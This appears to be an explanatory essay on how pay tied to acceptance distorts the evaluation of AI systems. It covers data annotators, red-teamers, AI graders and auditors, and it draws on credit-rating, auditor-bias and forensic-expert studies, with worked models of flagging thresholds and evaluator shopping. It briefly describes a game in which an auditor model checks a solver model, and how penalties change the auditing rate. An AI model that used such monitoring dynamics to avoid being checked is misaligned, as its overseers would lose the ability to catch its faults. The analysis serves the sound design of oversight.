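# How pay that depends on acceptance affects the evaluation of AI

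## How judgements about AI systems are bought

Somebody has to judge whether an AI system works and whether it is safe, both before its release and while people use it. Companies buy much of this judgement. They hire freelancers to rate a chatbot's answers and specialists to make it misbehave, they use other AI models as automatic graders, and some hire outside auditors. Often the seller of a judgement keeps its access, or receives some or all of its pay, only if a client or user accepts what it delivers. Pay on these terms is acceptance-contingent. Such terms are common in commerce because a buyer who has to pay for whatever is delivered will get a lot of poor work. But a seller who expects the client to reject bad news has a reason to withhold it.

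### A flawed task

Annotators label data by hand so that AI systems can learn from the labels. Some draw boxes around cars and pedestrians in street scenes that a LiDAR scanner has recorded as clouds of laser-measured points. In faulty recordings, the points of a wall or a parked van slide from one moment to the next. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022), a study of outsourced data work in Latin America, reproduces the instructions for one such labelling project. Before starting, the worker had to check the whole scene for sliding points. If the slide made an object 0.3 metres larger than normal, or a flat wall 0.3 metres thick, and affected several boxes, the customer could not use the task and the worker had to cancel it. The writer of the instructions used a row of exclamation marks to stress that workers would not be paid for such a task.

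Suppose the annotator is forty minutes into a task when she notices a wall that looks about 0.3 metres thick. If she cancels, she is certain to lose forty minutes' pay, but if she finishes and submits, she may still be paid in full, provided the reviewer does not measure the wall. She can submit it without feeling dishonest, because the wall is a borderline case and people tend to decide borderline cases in the way that gets them paid.

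Contracts differ in how much a worker's pay depends on acceptance. Toloka, a Dutch company that runs the data-work platform Mindrift, owes a worker payment if she completes the task to its specification and "Toloka and/or the Customer accepts your Output" (Toloka, 2026). Toloka or the customer may reject work that misses the specification and is unusable, and any rework is at the worker's own expense. But if Toloka decides that a task became unusable through no fault of hers, it pays her for the portion she completed. The LiDAR annotator would have a better claim to payment under these terms.

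### Who judges, and who relies on the verdict

The annotator is an evaluator, meaning anyone or anything that judges an AI system or its outputs. Her boxes are training data, but the same workforce also judges working systems. Some of the people Miceli and Posada studied compared one search engine's results with a competitor's. Her client is the party that chooses or pays her, very often the system's developer. The relying parties, such as users, investors and regulators, act on an evaluator's verdict without having paid for it.

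Flagging means reporting a failure, a doubt or a breach of a standard. Some platforms provide a button for it. Kaya Tasks lets annotators skip a task with unclear instructions up to five times a day and asks them for the reason (*What is the Skip Task feature?*). Neevo may also ask for a reason, and it doesn't pay for the skipped task (*What happens when I "Skip this task?"*). Miceli and Posada found that Venezuelan platform workers used Facebook and WhatsApp to tell one another about buggy tasks, but had no way to send feedback to the firms that had ordered the work.

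A wrongful pass is a favourable verdict on something that fails the standard. The annotator gives a wrongful pass by boxing the sliding wall and submitting the scene as sound data, whether or not anyone finds out.

Annotators seldom deal directly with a developer, because they work through a vendor. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a study for the Dutch research organisation SOMO, Silva counted at least 30 intermediaries that supply human data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Some are outsourcing firms with employees or contract staff, and others are crowdwork platforms, where independent contractors earn money for each task only if the client rates the work positively. Annotators deliver labels, rankings or scores, and the vendor bundles thousands of them for the developer, which uses them to train or test a model. The model's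 users also rely on these judgements, mostly without knowing it.

Red-teamers attack an AI system much as penetration testers attack a computer network. They deliver findings, such as a prompt and the dangerous answer it drew out. The developer or contest organiser decides whether a finding counts. Developers use the findings to make repairs, and outsiders may take a long attack that finds nothing as a sign of safety. Red-teamers are unusual among evaluators because they submit reports of failure for the client to accept. Paying per accepted finding can therefore produce too many reports as well as too few.

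An AI grader is a model, usually a language model, that scores the outputs of other models. It is not paid, but the nearest equivalent is that a developer keeps, adjusts or replaces it depending on whether people find its scores useful. The scores go to the developer's engineers or to a public leaderboard where customers compare products.

Auditors deliver an opinion on a developer or its systems. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims, intended to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. They use "assessment" more broadly, so the term may include a quick outside test of a model that doesn't count as an audit. They expect users, policymakers, investors and insurers to rely on the results.

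In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) distinguish three kinds of auditor: the developer's own staff, external auditors whom the developer selects or pays, and independent auditors such as public bodies or academics. They also split an audit into designing it, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. Different parties can take on each step, so a developer might have no say in the judging but still control much of the evidence.

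Deployers are also paid in this way, although they are not evaluators. A deployer here is a firm that uses an AI system to serve customers and is paid for the result, for instance through a fee for each complaint its chatbot settles. The firm delivers the system's output to people who rely on it when they act.

### What "acceptance" can mean

People use "acceptance" for three different acts. In the contractual sense, a client accepts an evaluator's work when it agrees that the work is good enough. Appen (2022), a large data vendor, gave its customers five business days to review deliverables and ask for revisions. A client can also accept work by doing nothing. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork site that closed permanently on 30 September 2026, automatically approved any submission that the requester had ignored for 30 days, according to its *Closure FAQs* (2026).

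A client's decision to accept or reject work does not establish whether the work is correct. *Whose AI Dream?* (2022), an interview study of annotators, describes a client who rejected labels for failing to separate dry grass from gravel, although the client's initial guideline had not asked for that distinction.

A developer can accept an audit report and pay for it in full without ever using or publishing it. Brundage and colleagues write that when developers open non-public information to outside assessors, they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment, usually under contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so they are well placed to know, but they also have a stake in the larger auditing industry they recommend.

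Users also judge an AI system's output when they accept it, as when a programmer keeps a suggested line of code or a customer closes a support chat without asking for a human. They often have no way to check the output, so a customer can leave satisfied with a wrong answer about a refund.

### Written and unwritten conditions

An explicit contingency is a contract term that makes a fee depend on the verdict or on acceptance. Toloka's payment clause is one example. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement* contained another, which let requesters reject a task for good cause and owe nothing for it. Both clauses make payment depend on an acceptable delivery. Neither penalises workers for flagging a flaw, but a report of a flaw is seldom what the client ordered.

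In plenty of annotation work, pay does not depend on acceptance. The Argentine outsourcing firm in Miceli and Posada's study paid regular salaries. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), a comparison of two ways of scoring quality, the vendor Snorkel AI paid its recruited annotators an hourly rate, typically $100 to $150, and they could skip any task they felt uncomfortable completing. An annotator paid by the hour has much less to lose by stopping to say that something looks wrong than one whose pay depends on acceptance.

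An implicit contingency is an expectation, not written in any document, that future work or access depends on a favourable verdict. It is harder to detect because an evaluator can act on it without the client saying anything. A single technology company sometimes accounts for between 14 and 48 per cent of a data vendor's revenue, according to Silva. Google supplied about 30 per cent of Appen's revenue when it announced the end of their contract in 2024, citing efficiency. Appen then cut costs by $13.5 million and reduced its staff by at least 100. The episode shows how much a vendor can lose when a large client leaves, though it is not evidence that Appen lost the contract over an unwelcome verdict.

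Control over an evaluator's access to models can give others influence over its judgements, just as money can. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, can test a model before release only if the developer hands it over. The Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until release, but dropped that request in October 2026, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Telegraph story carried by The Straits Times. The story doesn't link either decision to the institute's verdicts, but an evaluator in this position still depends on access that others can withdraw.

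A public evaluator may also face pressure from its own government. The US counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the Commerce Department. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026).

The table gives the usual arrangement for each kind of evaluator, and for deployers. Exceptions are common, above all among auditors.

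| | Who chooses | Who pays | Who accepts | Who bears the cost of a wrongful pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators and vendors | Developer picks the vendor; vendor admits the annotators | Developer pays the vendor; vendor pays the annotators | Vendor or developer | Developer first, then the system's users |
| Red-teamers | Developer or contest organiser | Developer or contest organiser | Developer or contest organiser | Users, third parties and the developer |
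| AI graders | Developer or leaderboard operator | Whoever runs the grader pays for the computing | Whoever decides to keep using the grader | Users, and readers of the scores |
| Auditors | Often the developer, sometimes a public body | Often the developer, sometimes taxpayers | Developer, or a regulator where the law provides for one | Users, investors, insurers and the public |
| Deployers (not evaluators) | Business customer | Business customer | End user or business customer | End user and business customer |

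In most rows, the party that pays also decides whether to accept the work, but its interest in an accurate judgement varies. A developer that trains on bad labels gets a worse model, so it has reason to catch a wrongful pass, even where its payment rules discourage the annotator from helping. It has less incentive to catch one in an audit, because a clean verdict helps it release and sell the model, and much of the harm from a mistaken one falls on people outside the contract.

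### Why outside verdicts matter more now

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that AI systems still received less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or company accounts. They also pointed to cases in which tests by the British institute and its American counterpart had found safety problems that the developers fixed before releasing the models.

Governments have since given such judgements a larger role. A US order calls on developers to let the government see powerful new models before their public release, according to CBS News's *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws that create a state registry of AI auditors and a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs), according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).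 An IVO is a private body that a government licenses to assess AI developers against public safety aims.

CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that a senior OpenAI executive had endorsed a plan for compulsory third-party safety reviews. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the advocacy group Transparency Coalition expects the new auditors to act like financial accounting firms. That comparison raises a complication, because a company ordinarily pays the accountants who audit its books.

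Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. An investor or regulator who cannot tell a good test from a poor one will have trouble knowing whether a system deserved to pass, and may have little to judge by except who chose and paid the evaluator.

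## Why pay tied to acceptance reduces flagging

An evaluator rarely knows for certain that a system fails its standard. Her evidence leaves her with some doubt, and she has to decide whether the doubt is large enough to report. Her decision depends partly on what each verdict would earn her.

### The flagging threshold

Suppose a developer hires a small firm to check whether a system meets a safety standard. After testing it, the firm thinks the system fails with probability p. If the firm passes the system, it earns its fee, F, and can expect further work worth V from the developer. But if the system actually fails the standard, someone exposes the wrongful pass with probability q, and exposure costs the firm L in damages, fines and lost customers. If the firm flags the system, the developer rejects the report, pays nothing and hires someone else next time.

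Passing is therefore worth, on average,

F + V − pqL

and flagging is worth nothing. The firm earns more by passing as long as

p < (F + V) / (qL)

The right-hand side is the flagging threshold, the level of doubt at which it starts to pay to flag.

In an invented example, a firm that passes a system earns a $50,000 fee and $200,000 in future business, or $250,000 in total. If the system is certain to fail, passing it carries a one-in-ten chance of exposure and a $5 million loss, which costs the firm $500,000 on average. The threshold is therefore 250,000 divided by 500,000, or 50 per cent. A firm that thinks the system has a 45 per cent chance of failing still gains $25,000 on average by passing it.

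One remedy is to pay the fee whatever the verdict. The fee then no longer affects the firm's decision, and the threshold falls to V / (qL), or 40 per cent. This changes the verdict on the system with a 45 per cent chance of failing, but the improvement is small because the future business, which is worth four times the fee, still implicitly depends on acceptance.

| Change to the example | The firm passes a system if it puts the chance of failure below |
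|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Developer pays the fee whatever the verdict | 40% |
| Fee depends on a pass, but no future business does | 10% |
| Chance of exposure rises to 20% | 25% |
| Chance of exposure falls to 5% | 100% |
| Firm can lose only $1 million | Any level, even certain failure |

The last row describes freelancers and small firms, who cannot lose more than they have. If a firm with $1 million in assets faces a possible court award of $5 million, it has no financial reason to worry about the other $4 million.

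For everyone else, doubling the penalty L halves the threshold if nothing else changes, but someone has to do the checking, and it costs money. Economists study this problem with inspection games, in which one player is tempted to cheat and another decides how often to pay for a check. When the penalty doubles, cheating becomes less attractive, checks turn up less, and the checker cuts back until q has fallen by about half, so the expected penalty, qL, ends up where it started. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, a 2026 paper, finds this "paradox of penalties" in a game between an AI model that solves tasks and another that audits it. In that game, a larger penalty for the solver lowers the rate of auditing in equilibrium, while the solver's rate of good behaviour depends only on the auditor's payoffs. This suggests making checks cheaper or rewarding the checker for finding something.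 The paradox would not arise if a law fixed the rate of checks in advance.

### The threshold that relying parties would want

The people who rely on the verdict have different sums at stake. Suppose that releasing a failing system would do them $100 million of harm, and holding back a sound one would cost them $10 million in lost benefits. They would want a flag whenever p × $100 million exceeds (1 − p) × $10 million, which is when p is above one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. The firm in the example would pass every system with p between 9 and 50 per cent, against the interests of the people who rely on it.

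If all of the firm's income were independent of the verdict, including income from future business, its reports would be useless because they would no longer separate good systems from bad ones. The firm would gain nothing by passing a system and would risk a penalty whenever it did, so it would flag every system about which it had the slightest doubt.

What is missing is a cost for false alarms. Suppose that flagging a sound system costs the firm c on average, perhaps because a retest clears the system and other clients hear about it. The firm now passes the system when

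p < (F + V + c) / (qL + c)

where F and V count only if they depend on the verdict. Let c be $50,000. With pay that does not depend on the verdict at all, the threshold is 50,000 divided by 550,000, or about 9 per cent. This matches what the relying parties want, because the firm's expected penalties for the two kinds of mistake are in the same ten-to-one ratio as their losses. If future business again depends on a pass, the threshold jumps to 45 per cent, and if the fee does too, it reaches 55 per cent.

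A client therefore has reason to worry about needless alarms. If evaluators faced no penalty for false alarms, a modest reward for passing could stop them from flagging everything. In this example, about $45,000 would be enough, which is less than a fifth of the $250,000 the firm stands to gain.

### Shopping among honest evaluators

A client can also get a wrongful pass from evaluators who have no wish to please it. Any test can miss a fault, so the client can try several evaluators or tests and use only the most favourable result, a practice called evaluator shopping.

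Suppose each evaluator is honest but misses a bad system 20 per cent of the time. If four evaluators work independently, the chance that all of them catch it is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. In the other 59 per cent of cases, at least one evaluator passes the system, and the client can publish that report and withhold the others.

Suppose also that half of all systems are bad and that evaluators wrongly flag 20 per cent of the good ones. If every client used a single evaluator, 20 per cent of the systems that passed would be bad. If every client could try up to four, almost all the good systems would get a pass, but so would 59 per cent of the bad ones. About 37 per cent of the systems with a pass would then be bad, even though each evaluator is as accurate as before. If clients had to publish every result, a reader who saw three flags and one pass would put the chance of a bad system at about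 94 per cent.

The 59 per cent figure depends on the evaluators making their mistakes independently. If all four run the same test, they will miss the same systems, and the client gains nothing by asking again. Shopping helps the client most where competent evaluators often disagree. In *Credit Rating Industry*, a survey of research on credit ratings, Jeon and Lovo (2013) write that the more complex an investment is, the more its ratings vary, which gives its seller more room to pick the best one. A developer can similarly run many versions of a model through a single test and pick the best result. In a simulation for *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), choosing the best of ten privately tested versions raised the top score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, by about 100 points.

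Readers who know that clients shop for favorable evaluations can discount the ones they see, but that only partly solves the problem. In *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, Sangiorgi and Spatt (2015) built a model in which every rating agency is truthful and every investor is rational. If investors know which agencies a bond's issuer has approached, they assume the worst about any rating it withholds, so the issuer has to publish them all. If they don't know, a lone rating might be the only one the issuer bought or the better of two. Investors allow for this by paying less, and on average they pay the right amount. But they can't tell the two cases apart, so they fund some projects that the hidden rating would have stopped.

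The remedy in this model is to disclose every contact between issuer and agency. Charging for ratings in advance makes each extra attempt more expensive, which reduces ratings shopping but doesn't end it. For AI evaluations, the equivalent would be a public record of every evaluator a developer approached and every test it commissioned, including any it abandoned.

### Whether reputation keeps evaluators honest

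Evaluators can reply that selling a wrongful pass would ruin their business, because their verdicts are worth money only while people believe them. Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely a bond is to default, have made this argument for years. The seller of the bond usually pays for the rating, an arrangement called issuer-pays. In economists' formal models, whether the argument holds depends on where the agency's income comes from and how easily others can catch it inflating a rating.

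*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models a rating agency that gets an imperfect private signal of whether an investment is good or bad. The agency posts its fee in advance, but the issuer sees the proposed rating before deciding whether to buy it, and no issuer buys a bad one. The agency therefore earns its fee only by reporting "good". If the investment later defaults, investors discover whether the agency lied, and if it did, they ignore its ratings from then on. The agency tells the truth when its fee is smaller than the future profit it would expect to lose by lying, and rates every investment good when the fee is larger.

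In the worked example, the prospect of future business tempts the firm to pass a bad system. Bolton and colleagues' model has the same flagging threshold, but there that prospect keeps the rating agency honest, because issuers will not pay for ratings that investors ignore. Both effects can act on the same evaluator. Future business encourages honesty if clients come because relying parties trust the verdicts, and discourages it if they come because the verdicts are lenient. Bolton and colleagues also find that an agency is more inclined to inflate ratings for an issuer that brings it repeat business or large deals.

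The honest outcome is less likely when many investors take ratings at face value, because an issuer can then sell more with a good rating and will pay more for it. It is also less likely when defaults are rare, because a lie is then less likely to be discovered. Both conditions are typical of a boom. In a two-period version of the model, the agency inflates its first rating whenever it values second-period profits less than first-period profits, as it might near the end of a boom. In *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, Bar-Isaac and Shapiro use a different model, in which the value of a reputation rises and falls with economic conditions, and also find that ratings are less accurate in good times.

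In Bolton and colleagues' model, two truthful rating agencies serve the market worse than one, because the issuer can shop between them for a better rating. An agency that always inflates its ratings is worse than no agency, since trusting investors buy too much and sophisticated ones stay away. If the issuer must pay before it sees the rating, the agency has no reason to inflate it, but the issuer can still shop around and the agency may become less careful.

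A good reputation can even lead an agency to inflate its ratings. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, found that concern for reputation keeps an agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. If complex products become a major source of income, the agency is lax some of the time, and once its reputation is good enough it inflates every rating. As Jeon and Lovo explain, investors in the model cannot tell whether an agency is committed to the truth or is honest only while that benefits it. The more they trust it, the more it can charge for a high rating, so an opportunistic agency builds up trust and then profits by inflating its ratings.

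An AI assessor that only evaluates advanced models for their developers looks like the specialised agency in this model. Philanthropy may help, because a grant gives the assessor some income that it keeps even if it annoys a developer. Brundage and colleagues report that AI assessment organisations generally rely on a mixture of philanthropic money and payments from AI companies. The protection would depend on the size of the grant and on whether the donor cares about accuracy.

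Jeon and Lovo's survey lists further conditions for reputation to work, which new evaluators may struggle to meet. Reputation works poorly if the evaluator's own information is often wrong. An agency that wants to look accurate but doubts its own tests does best to repeat what everyone already believes, because that is most likely to prove correct. Reputation also works poorly for a newcomer that must establish itself quickly or go out of business. In one model, the newcomer needs a track record so urgently that its promise to report truthfully isn't credible. AI auditing has many newcomers, and its methods are still unsettled. A firm in this position might hesitate to flag a popular system even without pressure from its client.

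It also matters whose good opinion the evaluator needs. *The Economics of Credit Rating Agencies* (Sangiorgi and Spatt, 2017) points out that an agency may want to seem tough to investors and lenient to issuers. Investors eventually see which bonds default, but issuers learn how lenient an agency is every time they talk to it.

Other economists are more optimistic. Cole and Cooley, in *Rating Agencies*, argue that reputation does ensure sound ratings in equilibrium and that blaming the issuer-pays model is a mistake, though they accept that some distortion will always remain because buyers of ratings need not reveal them. Piccolo and Shapiro (2022), in *Credit Ratings and Market Information*, find that market prices can also discipline rating agencies. When traders buy and sell a borrower's credit risk, the price reflects their view of that risk, which makes a rating that is out of line easier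 to spot. An informative market therefore raises q in the worked example.

The reputation argument suits bonds well because a default is public. Even so, Bolton and colleagues had to make what they call the "somewhat extreme" assumption that investors can tell perfectly, after a default, whether the agency lied. With AI, it may be hard to establish that a system failed at all. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice to one user in ten thousand, no public event reveals it, and if someone does trace the harm, the auditor can say that its tests were reasonable at the time. Concern for reputation probably restrains AI evaluators less than it restrains rating agencies, unless outsiders repeat the tests or keep good records of what goes wrong.

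### Bias without intent

Pay and loyalty can affect what the evaluator believes as well as whether she reports it. Suppose she has the well-designed contract described above, under which she flags a system if she puts its chance of failure above about 9 per cent, and that a neutral reading of the evidence would put the chance at 12 per cent. If working for the developer leads her to estimate 7 per cent, she will pass the system and sincerely believe that she should.

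Professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them, an effect that Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call "moral seduction" in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) looked for this effect in three experiments.

The study began with 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each read five short cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer and decided whether to approve the company's treatment. Half were told that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor considering buying in. Those working for the company approved its treatment 29 per cent of the time, against 21 per cent for those working for the investor. The difference was narrowly statistically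 significant (p = .037).

An eight-point gap is modest, but a very light nudge produced it. No auditor met a client, had to justify a decision or stood to gain from a favourable answer. The auditors also had reasons to guard against bias. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after a conviction for obstructing justice.

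The other experiments paid for accuracy. In each, 112 members of the public worked in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. They read about a fictional company, and the agents advised their principals on its price. Each agent then gave the experimenter a valuation, knowing that the principal would never see it. In the experiment that varied agents' pay, an agent earned an extra $3 if this valuation was within $3 million of a panel of professors' estimate of $14 million. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

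The agents in this experiment worked under three pay schemes. Some received a flat $9, others received $3 plus a share of their principal's gains, and the rest received $3 plus future business worth up to $10, at the principal's discretion. Moore and colleagues expected a larger financial stake to produce a larger bias, but the pay scheme made no significant difference to the private valuations, and agents on the flat fee also favoured their principals.

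The experiment is good evidence that a flat fee does not remove bias, but only weak evidence that contingent pay adds no further bias. Only 56 of the participants were agents, so fewer than 20 were under each scheme, and a sample that small could easily miss a real effect of pay. The agents had also advised their principals on the price just before they were asked to be neutral, which is closer to a consultant's work than an auditor's.

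The agents partly recognized that their role had affected them, but greatly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought their estimates were $0.13 million too low, but they were $4.2 million below the professors' figure. Sellers' agents thought theirs were $0.89 million too high, but they were at least $2.9 million above it. In the remaining experiment, the researchers paid every agent a flat $9 and varied how well agents knew their principals. The gap persisted, with sellers' agents at $16.5 million and buyers' agents at $11.3 million. Agents who never met their principals seemed somewhat less biased, but the difference could have been chance. More than half of all agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only a quarter were.

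Penalties are a poor remedy for this kind of bias. An evaluator who believes that the system is sound does not expect to be exposed, so she gives little thought to a larger L. Moore and colleagues make a similar argument about the tougher criminal penalties for accounting fraud that the United States introduced in 2002. Those penalties were based on the assumption that auditors know when they are being partial. They are also remote and uncertain, whereas the auditor knows the client.

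In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess sex offenders from their case files. The researchers first trained them to use two standard instruments, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) and the Static-99, which estimates the risk of reoffending. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, each expert then spent 15 minutes with a lawyer, who told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. Both groups met the same lawyer and assessed the same files, and each expert was paid $100 a file whatever the score.

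On the three main cases, experts who believed they were working for the prosecution gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average than those who believed they were working for the defence. When the researchers compared every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher in 29 per cent of pairs. Ordinary error should produce that result in fewer than 3 per cent of pairs. Across the cases and instruments, the gap between the two groups reached 0.85 standard deviations, which psychologists count as large. Only four experts guessed that the assignment was not genuine.

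Lawyers in real trials choose their experts, so a gap between the two sides' scores could simply mean that each side found someone who already agreed with it. Earlier court data could not rule this out. Palo Alto University describes a field study of trials in which opposing experts had scored the same offenders on the PCL-R. Their agreement was only .39, where 1 is perfect, and the differences favoured the side that had hired them. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014) explain in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* that the experiment could separate this kind of selection from the effect of working for a side because it assigned experts to sides at random. The experts' scores still diverged.

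The fee did not depend on the score, so explicitly contingent pay cannot explain the result. Some experts may have hoped for more work from the same lawyer, but the experiment cannot distinguish that hope from a wish to help the team. Not every expert was biased, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. When Murrie and Boccaccini later asked who was most vulnerable to this bias, the experts tended to name people unlike themselves. Public-sector experts suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones.

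Later experiments have had mixed results. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) report an online study in which 159 psychologists and psychology students judged the credibility of an allegation of child sexual abuse. The side that had supposedly hired them made no significant difference to their ratings, though every group rated the allegation low, which may have left little room for differences. But when participants picked out the most compelling evidence, those working for the defence chose more points against the allegation than those working for the alleged victim's side. Half the participants had to compare rival explanations in a grid, and this did not reduce the bias. Otzipka and Volbert also describe two earlier studies that used the same materials, one of which found the bias and one of which did not.

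Differences in how much discretion evaluators have may explain part of this unevenness. In the Murrie experiment, the gap was wider on the PCL-R, which leaves more to the expert's judgement, than on the more standardised Static-99. If the same holds for AI, an auditor who decides whether a developer's safeguards are "adequate" has more room for bias than one who counts how many of 500 fixed test questions a model answers correctly, although the second auditor's choice of questions can still be biased.

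Experiments with random assignment show that being hired by one side can change an expert's judgement, but outside experiments, experts also choose whom to work for. For *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, Neal (2016) surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty. About two-thirds would take a capital case from the prosecution, the defence or the court. Eighteen would refuse only the prosecution, and they opposed the death penalty more strongly than those who would work for anyone. No one would refuse only the defence. AI specialists also disagree about how dangerous the technology is, so a developer that chooses its own auditor can look for one who was never very worried and get an honest, favourable opinion without tying the fee to the verdict.

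## Credit ratings paid for by issuers

Credit ratings offer an unusually good test of whether an evaluator's pay affects its verdicts. Agencies have graded many thousands of bonds on a common scale, borrowers have since repaid or defaulted on them, and two of the largest agencies changed how they charge on known dates. Economists have used these records to estimate how much ratings rise when the issuer pays, but few of their studies show which feature of the payment causes the increase.

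### What a rating is and who pays for it

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to default, or miss a payment it owes, and how much investors would then recover. The scale runs from AAA at the top to D for debt already in default. Most grades in between also have plus and minus versions, and each step on the full scale is called a notch. Bonds rated BBB− or better are investment grade, and the rest are speculative grade, or junk.

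Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominate the credit rating business. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, describe who relies on the agencies' ratings. Investors use them to compare tens of thousands of securities quickly. Many pension funds and money market funds may hold only investment-grade bonds, and insurers have had to set aside more capital against bonds with lower ratings. These investors read the ratings for free, while the issuer wants a high rating more than an accurate one because a high rating lowers its borrowing costs.

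In February 2008, S&P charged companies up to 0.0425% of the amount borrowed to rate most bonds, with a minimum fee of $67,500. On a $500 million bond, the fee could reach $212,500. Companies that issued a lot of debt could negotiate other terms.

The agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. One explanation, cited by Becker and Milbourn, is that cheap photocopying spread at about that time and made it hard to stop subscribers from passing ratings on to people who had not paid.

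Regulators had already given issuers another reason to want a good rating. According to *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (Lucas, 2023), US bank regulators began requiring banks to hold extra capital against speculative-grade bonds in 1933. Other regulators later added ratings to the rules for insurers, brokers and pension funds. Thomas McGuire, who ran Moody's rating practice, warned in 1995 that because of these rules, issuers that had once paid for credibility with investors were now paying for "a license from a government", which an agency could keep selling even after investors stopped believing its ratings.

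### How agencies rated mortgage deals before 2008

A rating agency can use an ordinary company's published accounts to rate its bonds. Moody's and S&P made it a policy to rate essentially every taxable corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, so an issuer could not suppress a bad rating by refusing to pay.

Structured finance gave the client more control. An investment bank, the arranger, pools loans or other debts and sells bonds that are repaid from the pool. A pool of home loans backs a residential mortgage-backed security (RMBS). A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) works similarly, but its pool may include mortgage-backed securities. The arranger divides the claims on the pool into layers, called tranches. Losses fall on the lowest tranche first, so the top one can earn an AAA rating even if many of the loans are risky.

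The agency's main decision is how large the AAA tranche may be. Suppose a pool is worth $500 million and, according to the agency's model, losses above 30 per cent are rare enough to meet its AAA standard. The top 70 per cent, or $350 million, can then be rated AAA. Investors pay more for AAA bonds, so the arranger gains from every extra percentage point the agency allows.

*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) describes how a CDO got its ratings. The agencies gave arrangers free access to their software, so an arranger often knew the model's likely result before asking for a rating. The arranger then sent an outline of the deal to one or more agencies. An agency that took the job received more details, and the two sides might negotiate over the assumptions. If they could not agree, the arranger could pay a small fee to break the contract and go to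 another agency. The offer document usually made the sale conditional on particular ratings from named agencies, so an arranger that did not get those ratings had to change the deal.

For mortgage-backed securities, the agencies received nothing for their initial reviews or for negotiating the structure, according to *Agencies agree fee reform*, a report in the trade magazine Risk. The New York attorney general complained that they earned their fee only if the deal went through (*Rating Agency Reforms Underway in NY*, ProgramBusiness, 2008). *Credit agencies still have questions to answer* (Lashinsky, 2007) also described the fee as "contingent on the sale". An agency that insisted on a smaller AAA tranche therefore risked doing the analysis for little or nothing.

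The agency also risked its future business. Lucas writes that only a handful of arrangers bought the ratings for mortgage-backed and similar securities, so each arranger mattered a great deal to an agency. Sangiorgi and Spatt cite a 2007 press report that Moody's share of the market for rating commercial mortgage deals fell from 75 to 25 per cent after it raised its standards.

### What happened when the payer changed

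S&P's switch to charging issuers in 1974 comes close to a controlled experiment, because Moody's had switched four years earlier and rated many of the same bonds. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher than S&P did. After S&P started charging issuers, its ratings rose until the gap disappeared. Better company finances cannot explain this, because they should have raised both agencies' ratings.

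S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a category. This reduced the interest investors demanded by roughly 10 basis points and saved an issuer $51,000 a year, or more than $222,000 in 2010 dollars. S&P gave higher ratings only to bonds that posed a greater conflict of interest, which Jiang and colleagues measured by higher expected fees or lower credit quality.

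The study isolates the effect of who pays but not the effect of contingent fees, because S&P came to depend on issuers for its current fees and its future business at the same time. The choice of rater is unlikely to explain the result, since both agencies rated every bond in the comparison.

A more favourable reading of the same episode is that S&P raised its ratings because it had learned something good about the companies. An issuer may share private information with an agency it has hired that an agency selling to investors would never see. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that after the switch, agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and more timely at predicting default, relative to agencies paid by investors. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher future profits.

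Both accounts may be partly right. Private information could help an agency rank borrowers correctly, while the fee leads it to rate them all slightly too high. The increases are concentrated among bonds with high fees or weak credit, which favours the conflict-of-interest account. This evidence is not conclusive, because the issuers who pay most may also have the most private information to share.

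### More agencies to choose from

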